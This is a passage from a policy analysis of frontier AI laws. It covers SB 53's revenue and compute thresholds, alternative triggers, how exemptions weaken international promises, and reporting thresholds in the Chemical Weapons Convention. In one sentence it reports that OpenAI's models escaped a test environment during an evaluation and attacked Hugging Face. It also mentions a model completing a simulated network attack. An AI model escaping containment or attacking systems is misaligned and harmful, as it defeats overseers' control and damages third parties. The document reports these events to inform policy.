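*More on SB 53*, published in the newsletter Out of Control while the bill was before the legislature, makes the most direct argument against the revenue test: "A 10^26-FLOP model doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." If legislators fear what a model can do, its developer's revenue is irrelevant. The post doesn't favor wider coverage, and holds that SB 53's burdens outweigh its benefits for companies of every size. It objects that the exemption contradicts the law's own reasoning, which the legislature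 nearly conceded in its findings about future models from smaller companies.

Supporters can answer that the compute test identifies models that might be dangerous, while the revenue test identifies companies that can afford to write long reports about them. Revenue also gives some indication of how many people could misuse a model, since a company with few customers usually has few users.

The point about exposure fails for open-weight models. Moonshot and Z.ai both earn less than $500 million a year, but anyone can download the models they publish. The point also fails for a company that uses its model only for its own research, because the concern there is theft or loss of control, which doesn't depend on the number of customers.

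The affordability argument justifies exempting small developers from writing a yearly framework or hiring an auditor. But California also can't fine them for making false statements about catastrophic risk, and affordability doesn't justify that exemption because telling the truth costs nothing extra. A legislature could accept every argument for the revenue test and still extend the fines to all frontier developers.

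### France's fifty-employee rule

Economists' general objection to thresholds is that companies may stop growing to stay under them. Their standard example is France, where a firm with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. French tax returns show far more firms with 49 employees than with 50.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used that gap to estimate the cost of the rule. In their model, a firm with n workers and a manager of ability α produces αf(n), where f(n) grows more slowly as the firm gets larger. Every worker earns the wage w. The firm's profit is:

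- up to 49 workers: αf(n) − wn
- from 50 workers: αf(n) − τwn − F

Here τ is the factor by which the rules raise the cost of each worker, and F is a fixed cost. A firm stays at 49 workers when its profit there is higher than the best profit it could make with 50 or more. More firms bunched at 49 and fewer large firms above 50 imply higher costs from the rules. Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules worked like a 2.3% tax on labour and cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

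Other economists have estimated a much smaller cost. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (2012) fitted a similar model to the same kind of gap and got a one-time cost of about a year's average salary plus a payroll tax of 0.04%.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, went further and questioned whether the gap was real. Employers report their own headcount on tax returns and face no tax penalty for errors. Payroll records list each employee, and errors in them bring heavy fines. When Askenazy and colleagues counted employees from the payroll records, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer workers than they had rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Many French firms therefore seem to have grown past 50 while still reporting 49. Garicano and colleagues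 maintain that their results hold after accounting for evasion, so the size of the effect on growth remains open.

An AI company is even less likely to hold back its growth to stay under a threshold. If crossing $500 million in revenue added $2 million a year in reporting and audit costs, that would be 0.4% of its sales, and the company would have to turn away customers to avoid it. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue rose by about half between April and June 2026, and a company growing that fast would cross the threshold without much thought.

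The more useful lesson from France is about misreporting. Tax authorities and investors have reasons to check a company's revenue. Training compute is closer to the headcount on a French tax return, because the developer supplies the number and outsiders can only estimate it. A developer can also stay under the compute threshold honestly and give up little, because a run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations produces almost the same model as one of 1.05 × 10^26. Brookings mentions the worry that companies will do this, or arrange their business to stay under the revenue threshold, though no one seems to have documented a case.

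### The retailer and the laboratory

Because SB 53 counts revenue from any business, its revenue test can cover a retailer and exempt a well-funded AI laboratory. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers.

The first half of this complaint is mostly theoretical, as the newsletter's author concedes. A retailer's sales matter only if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and licensing a model is far cheaper. Customising someone else's model probably doesn't meet that condition under the laws.

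The laboratory is a more serious problem. Supporters of the test can correctly point out that such companies are rare today and lose the exemption once they sell enough. But a laboratory that kept its best model to itself, to speed up its own research or to trade on financial markets, might stay under the revenue line, and exempt from regular reports, for years.

*More on SB 53* also raises the possibility that a large company will pay a small, exempt one to do the regulated work. A bank could hire a startup to train a model with 10^26 operations, and the bank would have no duties under the law as long as it didn't control the startup. The revenue test limits this a little, because the bank's payment counts as the startup's revenue. At $250 million a model, two contracts in a year would bring the startup to the $500 million line. If it earned anything more that year, its full duties would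 begin the following January.

### Other ways to draw the line

A good trigger would let developers determine before training whether the law applies, let outsiders check that determination, and identify the dangerous models. None of the candidate triggers does all three.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it track danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of one model | Mostly, though later training can add to it | Roughly; estimates are often off by a factor of two or more | Partly, and less each year |
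| Company revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes for listed companies, seldom for private ones | Hardly |
| Company spending on AI research | Yes, from the budget | An auditor could; the public mostly can't | Somewhat, but it misses efficient developers |
| Capital raised | Yes | Often, since companies announce funding rounds | Weakly, and it misses laboratories inside rich groups |
| Tested capability | No | Yes, with access to the model | Best, where good tests exist |

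Compute became the usual choice because it once had three advantages. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could predict roughly what a larger training run would produce, and could tell who was planning one from the demand for chips and energy.

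Reasoning models broke that pattern. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at coding and almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Compute has also become harder to count. It is unclear, for example, whether a developer should count a stretch of training twice if the run crashed and had to restart, or whether the law should cover a new model trained below the threshold using a better design that a covered model discovered. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for such questions, but each state can answer them differently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) doubts that training compute can be measured reliably at all, or that any fixed line separates high-risk systems from the rest.

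### Regulating the whole company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would have the law apply based on characteristics of the company rather than the model. Ball is a policy analyst who later worked in the White House and is now at OpenAI, and Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could instead count only spending on computing.

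Supporters of a threshold based on company spending give two reasons. A company's spending changes more slowly than its technology, so legislators would have to update the threshold less often. Many risks also arise from the company as a whole. A spy might steal the method for training a powerful model, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor one. A developer might own one model that acts well on its own and a weaker one that knows a lot about pathogens, and the combination could be more dangerous than either. American law already regulates banks and insurers as whole companies, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky.

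A covered company would report regularly on new abilities and dangers in any of its systems, so no one would have to decide what counts as a new model. The reports would also include the largest companies' smaller models, which SB 53's framework doesn't have to cover.

The spending test would cover the laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no sales. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations costs it about $500 million. Even if that run took half of its research budget, a far larger share than Epoch AI found at any of the three companies it studied, the budget would be $1 billion.

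An efficient American startup could match Kimi K2.5 and stay far below the threshold. Training that model took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $15 million at the midpoint prices. If that was between 10% and 23% of the spending on research computing behind the model, as at those three companies, the total was roughly $65 million to $150 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer two objections to their proposal. The first is that companies might split their research among several firms. They reply that courts already know how to look through such arrangements, and that the attempt would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the leaders, and they admit to having no very good solution. Strict limits on who may own powerful models would threaten personal liberty, they argue, and they doubt that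 such limits would work without close cooperation between governments. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models. So their proposal is a better way to identify the leading companies, but it would treat the efficient developers roughly as the state laws do.

### The ballot initiative of 2026

A proposed California ballot initiative tried to combine several triggers. Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would have covered companies with substantial AI research in California that met at least two of six tests of scale:

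- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business;
- more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year in spending on AI research and development;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products;
- training compute above 10^26 operations;
- more than 500 employees working on AI.

The company's AI also had to reach a capability threshold that a new state commission would set and review at least once a year. Until the commission set one, a system would qualify if it took more than 10^26 operations, passed three of five professional licensing exams, or could work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help.

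This definition avoids both of the errors in the revenue test. The laboratory with $2 billion and no sales meets the tests for capital and compute, and a retailer's ordinary sales don't count because only AI revenue does. A well-funded startup could also qualify through its valuation and capital even if its models took far less than 10^26 operations, whereas the state laws and the spending test would miss it. But the definition is complex. A private company's valuation is a matter of opinion between funding rounds, and a startup near several of the thresholds would need a lawyer to learn whether it was covered.

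Under the initiative, an open-weight model released under a fully open licence would no longer count as a covered system, but the company would have to assess the risks before releasing it.

The initiative would have gone well beyond transparency by letting a regulator delay new models and fine companies up to 20% of their Californian revenue. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the regulator to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by the companies (*A.G. File No. 2025-034*, 2026). The proponent, Alexander Oldham, withdrew the measure three weeks after the state issued its official summary, so it did not appear on the November ballot. Hackeling (2026) informed election officials of the withdrawal on 26 February in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26046*.

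### Testing what a model can do

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI define frontier models based on tests of dangerous abilities and keep the definition up to date.

The main weakness of attaching duties to dangerous abilities is timing, which remains a problem once training has begun. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some dangerous tendencies to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. For now, they would be cautious about attaching duties to clearly dangerous abilities.

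Developers also disagree about what counts as dangerous. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the capability levels at which leading companies promise extra precautions, and finds that they differ in scope, precision and the risks they include. It proposes a way to translate them into common numerical minimums for hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research, and lists the evidence an auditor would need for each. Until governments adopt common minimums like these, a legal test of capability would have to rely on each company's own definition or on a regulator's judgement.

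Outside testers can remove part of a developer's incentive to avoid finding out what its model can do. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 without needing Moonshot's training records or accounts. But their results came out only four days before Moonshot published the weights, which is late to start imposing duties. Outside testers also would not get a model that its developer never offers to anyone.

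## Does leaving small developers out weaken what a government can promise its rivals?

Yes, but it weakens some promises much more than others. A government whose AI law exempts small developers can't credibly promise that nobody in the country will build or release a dangerous system. It can still promise to take reasonable measures, though a rival would have reason to doubt that it has done so. The exemptions barely affect promises about the government's own conduct or about particular large companies.

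### Four kinds of promise

Suppose American and Chinese negotiators both worry about AI models that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The American side could offer at least four commitments.

| What the promise is about | Example | Could an uncovered developer break it? |
|---|---|---|
| The government's own conduct | We won't use such a model against your power grid | No, unless the government is using that developer |
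| Named large companies | These five companies will test for this ability before every release | No |
| Everyone in the country | Nobody under our authority will release such a model | Yes, with a single release |
| Reasonable measures | We will take reasonable measures to prevent such a release | Not by its own act, but the government may be at fault for leaving it uncovered |

Political scientists and international courts have explained most of the differences between these promises. Their work doesn't cover exemptions for small AI developers, so any conclusion about those exemptions is an inference.

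### The government's own conduct

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that human beings, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A startup can't break that promise. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body that drafts statements of international law, says in its commentary on state responsibility that a state is generally responsible for the conduct of its own government bodies and of people acting under their direction or control, but not automatically for the conduct of private persons.

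A government could still break its promise through a private company, and governments have used companies to get around commitments before. Because international rules prohibited import quotas, lawyers for the Nixon administration devised an arrangement in which Japanese steel producers "voluntarily" limited their sales to the United States (Chayes and Chayes, 1993, *On compliance*). A rival might suspect something similar in AI, and a startup with no reporting duties would be a convenient partner.

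A government could use a large covered company almost as easily, though. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk and lets developers redact published documents to protect national security. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Removing every threshold wouldn't change these provisions.

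Rivals may also blame a government for what its companies do, whatever the law says. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, quotes research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by DeepMind, which Google owned. The analysts treated the laboratory's abilities as an extension of American state power. If an exempt American startup's model attacked a Chinese network, officials in Beijing might well believe the American government was behind it. The exemption could then make them distrust a promise that the government had kept.

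### Named large companies

Exempting small developers doesn't weaken a government's promise about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because those companies are above every threshold, though such a promise has other weaknesses.

Washington relies on AI companies' cooperation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, found that voluntary information-sharing between AI laboratories and the federal government already faces hurdles. CNAS (2025) expects these arrangements to prove insufficient as transparency becomes more costly for the companies.

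A company can also break the promise by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* by LawAI, a research institute. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the EU's AI Office. LawAI contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

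The list of names also goes out of date. Smaller developers have recently matched the leaders' general abilities within about four to eight months, so a promise about five companies would soon leave out others whose models are as good as those that prompted the promise. The two governments could add names, but only after noticing the new companies and agreeing to include them.

### Promising that nobody will do it

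The main problem with the third promise is what the political scientist Robert Putnam called "involuntary defection", in which a leader means to keep an agreement but can't get it carried out at home. Putnam (1988) distinguishes this from voluntary defection, in which the leader chooses to break the agreement. The paper describes a head of government as negotiating at two tables at once, one abroad with other governments and one at home with legislators, interest groups and officials.

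Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home that an agreement needs to take effect. Most of his examples are failures of ratification in the ordinary sense. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for instance, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, and Congress failed to ratify the change. In Putnam's broader sense, ratification also fails if a government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the country's labour unions refuse to cooperate.

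Unlike the unions, an uncovered AI developer has not been asked to cooperate and may never have heard of the promise. The other government is still let down if the promise is broken, and it can foresee that risk before it signs. Putnam reports that fear of involuntary defection can prevent cooperation as effectively as actual defection. Between 1985 and 1987, West German officials held back from economic coordination partly because they doubted that the Reagan administration could deliver a cut in the American budget deficit, however sincere the president was.

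Putnam also notes that outsiders often can't tell voluntary from involuntary defection, and that a negotiator may pass off a deliberate breach as an involuntary one. Exempting small developers makes that easier. A government that wanted a model the agreement forbids could let an exempt company build it, then truthfully say that no law had allowed it to intervene.

Even if a law covered every developer, a government could not be sure of keeping its promise to rivals, because companies and individuals sometimes evade the law. Chayes and Chayes point out that many modern treaties formally bind states but aim to change what companies and individuals do, so they depend on each country's domestic regulation. Even rich countries can't be sure that their regulation will work. United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West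 Germany, both of which had export controls meant to prevent such sales.

How much an exemption weakens the promise depends on how many developers could break it and how likely each one is to do so. If *n* developers could release the forbidden kind of model, and each independently has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year, then:

chance of at least one release = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This example assumes that each developer able to breach the promise has an independent 2% chance of doing so in a given year, a figure invented for illustration. With five large developers, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 10%. Adding 20 smaller developers with the same individual chance raises it to about 40%. If covering the smaller developers halved their individual chance to 1%, the total would fall to about 26%. In this example, coverage makes the promise considerably more reliable,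 but a careful rival still wouldn't accept it as a guarantee.

### Promising a limit on computing instead

A government could avoid much of the problem by making a promise about computing instead of abilities. For example, it could promise that nobody in the country would train a model with more than 10^27 operations without telling the other side. A developer below the law's compute threshold would have to cross it before breaking that promise. The only exempt companies that could break it are those the law partly covers, such as a startup with a few billion dollars from investors and no sales.

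*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the best case that a government's promise to its rivals is hardly different if it covers only named companies instead of every developer. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which Belfield thinks possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of power. No academic group, open-source group or startup could pay for it. On this view, governments can concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies in the world.

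Belfield's argument assumes that progress will continue to come mainly from larger training runs, and he accepts that significant improvements in algorithms would weaken it. Moonshot has since matched xAI's Grok 4 with a tiny fraction of the compute. So the argument works only for abilities that the leaders alone have at a given moment, while a rival may also be worried about some that the leaders had the previous year.

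### Why a public pledge doesn't solve the problem

A government can make its promises more believable by tying its own hands, so that backing down would be very difficult or damaging. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who was trying in the 1950s to explain how the United States could credibly threaten war to defend its interests around the world.

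*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares two ways leaders can make a threat or promise credible. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters or other audiences will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money up front, for instance on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

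*Demonstrating Restraint* applies the idea of tying a leader's hands to reassurances instead of threats. A leader whose hands are tied keeps a promise as long as they would lose more than they gain by breaking it. According to the paper, the threat of a damaged reputation would probably not be enough on its own to deter a leader if AI offered their country overwhelming military superiority. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country benefited, and a country that had become dominant might not care what others thought.

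Neither account deals with a private company that nobody has told to keep the promise. A simple formula separates the two problems. Let *k* be the chance that the government does its own part, and *q* the chance that someone it doesn't control breaks the promise anyway:

chance that the promise holds = k × (1 − q)

Tying hands raises *k*, but in the invented example with 25 developers, *q* was 40%, so even a government that was certain to do its own part would have only a 60% chance of seeing the promise kept for a year. The exemption may also lower *k*, because a leader who can blame an uncovered startup is likely to suffer less political damage. This last point is an inference, since Fearon's model doesn't include private companies.

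Laws can be signals too. A 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts licensing and registration requirements for AI as sunk costs, because a government commits itself to them from the start. It also warns that AI companies may have interests at odds with those of their home countries. *Demonstrating Restraint* is sceptical of sunk costs as signals, because a government planning to exploit its AI would also accept them to look harmless. If so, extending a law to small developers would do little to prove a government's good intentions and would help mainly by lowering *q*.

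### Promising reasonable measures

International law treats the last two promises in the table differently. The International Law Commission's rule about private persons applies "in the absence of a specific undertaking or guarantee". A government that guarantees nobody in its territory will release a certain kind of model therefore takes on a responsibility it wouldn't otherwise have, and any developer could put it in breach. A government that promises to take reasonable measures is responsible only for its own failures.

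Lawyers call the second kind of obligation a due diligence duty, and it has existed in this form for about a century. In 1923, assassins on Greek territory killed several members of an international commission marking the border with Albania. A committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and pursue the criminals.

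The fullest modern account concerns deep-seabed mining, where companies need a state to sponsor them. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted the sponsor's duty to "ensure" that a company follows the rules as an obligation "of conduct" and not "of result". The state must do its utmost, but it isn't automatically liable whenever the company breaks a rule. It must adopt suitable laws and enforce them with some vigilance. The standard is stricter for riskier activities and can rise as scientific knowledge improves. A state falls short if it disregards plausible signs of risk, even where the scientific evidence is incomplete.

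In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to climate change. Some governments had argued that they weren't responsible for emissions from private companies. The court replied that states have a duty to regulate those companies. A state that fails to do so is responsible for its own failure, whether or not the companies' conduct can be attributed to it.

No international court seems to have applied this reasoning to AI. The climate opinion rests on climate treaties and on a customary duty to prevent serious environmental harm to other countries, a duty that may not cover a cyberattack by a startup's model. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which discusses an international obligation to regulate AI, notes that private companies have no duty under international human rights law to take precautions against existential threats from AI. A rival's legal protection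 therefore depends mostly on the government's promise and the domestic law behind it.

If a government promised to take reasonable measures, exempting small developers wouldn't automatically breach the promise. A standard that is stricter for riskier activities allows lighter rules for safer ones, regulators have few staff, and the largest jumps in AI hacking ability have come from the largest companies.

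California's legislature made the promise harder to defend by acknowledging, in one of SB 53's findings, that smaller companies' models might one day be dangerous. A government that has enacted such a finding can't claim that nobody foresaw the danger, as one that had never considered small developers could. The test used by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) is whether the state disregarded plausible signs of risk, and a legislature that records those signs and then does nothing comes close to doing so.

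The legislature arranged a yearly review, which is some evidence of diligence. When Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025, it was reasonable to leave small developers for later. That choice is less reasonable now that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has completed a simulated attack on a company network, and it will be even less reasonable if the first review, due on 1 January 2027, leads to no action. California would also have a better answer if the legislature had kept the July 2025 bill's duty to report on dangerous small developers.

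The EU's position is better because the European Commission can designate a small developer's model as posing systemic risk. But due diligence includes vigilant enforcement, and the Commission's power to designate such models is still untested. A rival could reasonably ask whether the AI Office is looking for them.

### Would covering small developers change anything?

One reply is that the American laws let even the companies they cover release a model that can attack networks, as long as those companies do the required paperwork and follow their own frameworks. The legislature described SB 53's aim as creating more transparency and added that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". Even if California applied all of SB 53's duties to every developer, the United States still couldn't promise that nobody would release such a model.

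This reply is mostly right about the state laws. The exemptions weaken an American guarantee less than the lack of any rule against releasing a dangerous model does.

The exemptions are harder to defend if a government has promised its rivals that it will take reasonable measures, because it needs information before it can take any. SB 53 lets the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to the federal government. A developer the law doesn't cover sends no reports, so federal officials may first learn that its model is dangerous from the people it has harmed.

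That reply doesn't work in the EU, where the AI Office can have a model withdrawn from the market. Whether the tier covers a developer therefore affects what the EU could stop, and so what it could promise its rivals.

### States can't make treaties

The US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires the consent of Congress for their other agreements with foreign powers. California, New York and Illinois therefore can't promise China anything on their own, and their legislatures didn't write these laws to support a federal promise. A critic could say that the thresholds in these laws are irrelevant to what Washington can offer.

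The exemptions matter less in state laws than they would in a federal law, but the state laws are the main American rules written specifically for frontier developers. If the president promised other countries reasonable measures, officials would have to cite those laws as part of the evidence. The federal government also could not disclaim responsibility for them, because the International Law Commission counts the acts of regional and local governments as acts of the state, and no government may use its internal law as an excuse for breaking an international obligation.

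A death penalty case shows how awkward this can be for a federal country. In 1999 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen in Arizona, while the court considered Germany's complaint. The court noted that the decision lay with Arizona's governor, who had to honor the country's international undertakings. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day, and the court later found that the United States had breached its obligations.

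The Supreme Court held in Missouri v. Holland (1920) that Congress may pass laws to carry out a treaty, and such a law could cover small developers regardless of state law. But there is currently no federal frontier AI law, and most states don't have one either, which is a bigger gap than any size or compute threshold.

The EU doesn't have this problem, since it can sign treaties itself. Its threshold therefore bears directly on its own promises.

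### What else could Washington use?

A developer that has no obligations under SB 53 is still subject to other laws. Hacking into a network is a federal crime, whatever the size of the company whose model was used. The federal government also has powers it could use before a crime occurs.

Export controls are the most obvious way for a government to restrict developers that frontier AI laws exempt. The Commerce Department can forbid a company to send certain technology abroad and can restrict sales of advanced chips, whatever the developer's revenue. But these powers work poorly for open-weight models. American export rules generally don't apply to software that its developer has already published, and a company that posts its weights online has no foreign customer for officials to block. The rules also don't stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

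Belfield would go further and give companies access to large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. That could work for the biggest training runs, but a run the size of Kimi K2.5's takes about 3,000 chips for 90 days, or roughly 6.5 million chip-hours at the midpoint of Denain and Wu's assumptions. A startup can rent that many chips, so the government would have to police fairly ordinary cloud computing contracts to catch such a run.

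In principle, emergency law could cover small developers that frontier AI laws exempt. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It would apply more easily to a startup selling a model to a hostile government than to one with only American customers. President Biden's 2023 order used a different law, the Defense Production Act, to make AI companies report to the government, but its threshold of 10^26 operations left out the same small developers.

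Courts may also block government action against companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War because Congress hadn't authorised it. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* places the case within a wider debate about how law should constrain the executive branch's use of AI. The injunction isn't a final ruling, but it would show a rival that the government's powers over AI companies have limits that officials may discover only in court.

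These powers partly answer the objection about small developers. Washington could probably stop an uncovered company from taking a specific action if it knew about the plan in time and was willing to fight a lawsuit. But the exemption removes the routine reports that would give it that knowledge. A rival also has little reason to rely on powers that the president may choose not to use. A Chinese negotiator would want to know who must tell the government about a dangerous model, and usually nobody has to report one built by a small American developer.

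### A line that a rival can check

For a rival, the best argument for a threshold is that a promise about a few very large training runs is easier to check than a vague duty on everyone. A run of 10^26 operations would use about 52,000 chips for 90 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, they would draw about 70 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and the electricity supply is hard to hide. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's would draw about 4 megawatts, which is hard to distinguish from the load of other modest data centres.

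Governments have valued promises they can check. Chayes and Chayes describe how the Reagan administration tested parts of a missile defence system while saying it was obeying a treaty with the Soviet Union. Pentagon lawyers had approved each test under detailed internal rules, but the rules were secret and depended on features that outsiders couldn't see. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. A rival would have much the same trouble checking whether thousands of developers were meeting a general duty to "act responsibly".

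The American thresholds, however, are hard to check as they stand. Outsiders can only roughly estimate training compute. California's incident reports and its summaries of risk from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law, so foreign officials would see only the published, redacted documents. A rival government could confirm that a company had posted a framework, but not that the company had followed it.

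Chayes and Chayes add that precise rules create loopholes, since anyone may lawfully come as close to a line as they like. A clear threshold is a good basis for a promise about large training runs, but it doesn't help a government promise anything about the abilities of AI models, because a rival has the most trouble watching developers below the line.

### What China's rules leave out

A government judges a rival's promise partly by what it can offer in return, and China's rules also have a large gap. The main ones, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, have been in force since August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. They don't apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

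The Chinese rules have no compute or revenue threshold, so a small startup with a public chatbot has to follow them. If the service could influence public opinion, the startup must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. China's internet regulator had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024, far more than the number of developers American state laws cover. The assessments are mostly about content, such as political material and discrimination, and don't amount to a test for dangerous hacking or biological abilities.

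The gap therefore depends on how a model is used rather than on size. A Chinese company could train the most capable model in the world, keep it for its own research and have no obligations under these rules.

| Developer and model | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with a public chatbot, trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP | No duties | Basic duties, and the stricter ones if the Commission designates the model | Covered, with registration if the service could influence opinion |
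| Startup that only posts the weights of the same model for download | No duties | Mostly exempt if the licence qualifies as open-source, unless designated | Unclear whether a download is a service to the public |
| Large company using a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP only in-house | Framework, incident reports and regular summaries to the state | Doubtful whether any duties apply | No duties |
| University model used only for research | No duties at 10^24 FLOP | No duties | No duties |

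An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives regulators a basis for broader rules but places no duties on in-house research. Belfield lists a draft Chinese AI law among the texts that tie scrutiny to training compute, but that draft doesn't seem to have become law.

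On paper, then, neither country can promise that nobody under its authority will build a dangerous model. China's government may be better able to keep such a promise than its rules suggest, because officials can pressure a company without a specific law and with little risk of losing in court. But foreigners can't easily see this pressure, and they would have few ways to find out if officials had decided not to use it. American rules are weaker but more visible, since anyone can read whom SB 53 exempts.

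The two gaps also affect different promises. If the negotiators were worried about companies secretly using AI to speed up their own research, the United States would have slightly more to offer, because California requires large developers to report on internal use. If they were worried about small companies publishing capable models, China would seem to have more to offer, because it doesn't exempt anyone based on size. But Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights after Britain and the United States warned about the model's hacking ability, so American negotiators would have as much reason to doubt a Chinese promise about such releases as Chinese negotiators would have to doubt an American one.

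## How do arms-control treaties treat small quantities and private parties?

Arms-control treaties usually ban a weapon for everyone but require reports only from people who handle a lot of the material. A chemist who makes a few grams of a nerve agent for medical research may have no obligations to international inspectors, but turning it into a weapon is a crime. Governments that distrust each other have accepted treaties of this kind for decades. Nuclear inspectors found in the 2000s that exempting small holders works only if someone can check that their holdings really are small.

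### The ban on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and now has 193 member states. Each promises never to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. That promise binds only governments, so Article VII requires each state to ban every person and company on its territory from the same activities, punish violations under its criminal law, and apply that law to its own citizens abroad.

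The Chemical Weapons Convention's bans apply to private people only if a state passes its own law. *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, includes a model law. It begins "No person shall" and lists the activities that the convention forbids to states, including helping or encouraging anyone else to carry them out. It adds two verbs that aren't in the treaty's list, "own" and "possess", to make the law effective against terrorists.

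Under the model law, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. There is no minimum amount, so someone who makes one gram of sarin to poison a neighbour has made a chemical weapon.

### What a small laboratory has to report

Reporting requirements under the Chemical Weapons Convention depend heavily on quantity. The convention sorts the chemicals it lists into three schedules. According to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons or easily could be, and that have few peaceful uses, although some are ingredients in medicines.

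Part VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets a laboratory make a total of less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without declarations or inspections. A laboratory that makes between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year needs its government's approval, and the government must declare the laboratory to the OPCW every year and admit inspectors. The exemption doesn't cover work on protection against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks, however little the laboratory makes.

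Less dangerous chemicals have higher thresholds, usually one for declarations and another for inspections. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) puts the declaration threshold at a tenth of the inspection threshold. The treaty text posted by the Federation of American Scientists gives the inspection thresholds, and *Thresholds*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, also gives the one for unscheduled chemicals.

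| Chemical | Declaration above | Inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, made for research or medicine | 100 g a year | 100 g a year |
| Schedule 2, the most tightly controlled group | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

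For chemicals outside Schedule 1, a plant that is increasing production starts filing reports well before inspectors can visit it, so the OPCW should already know about it by then.

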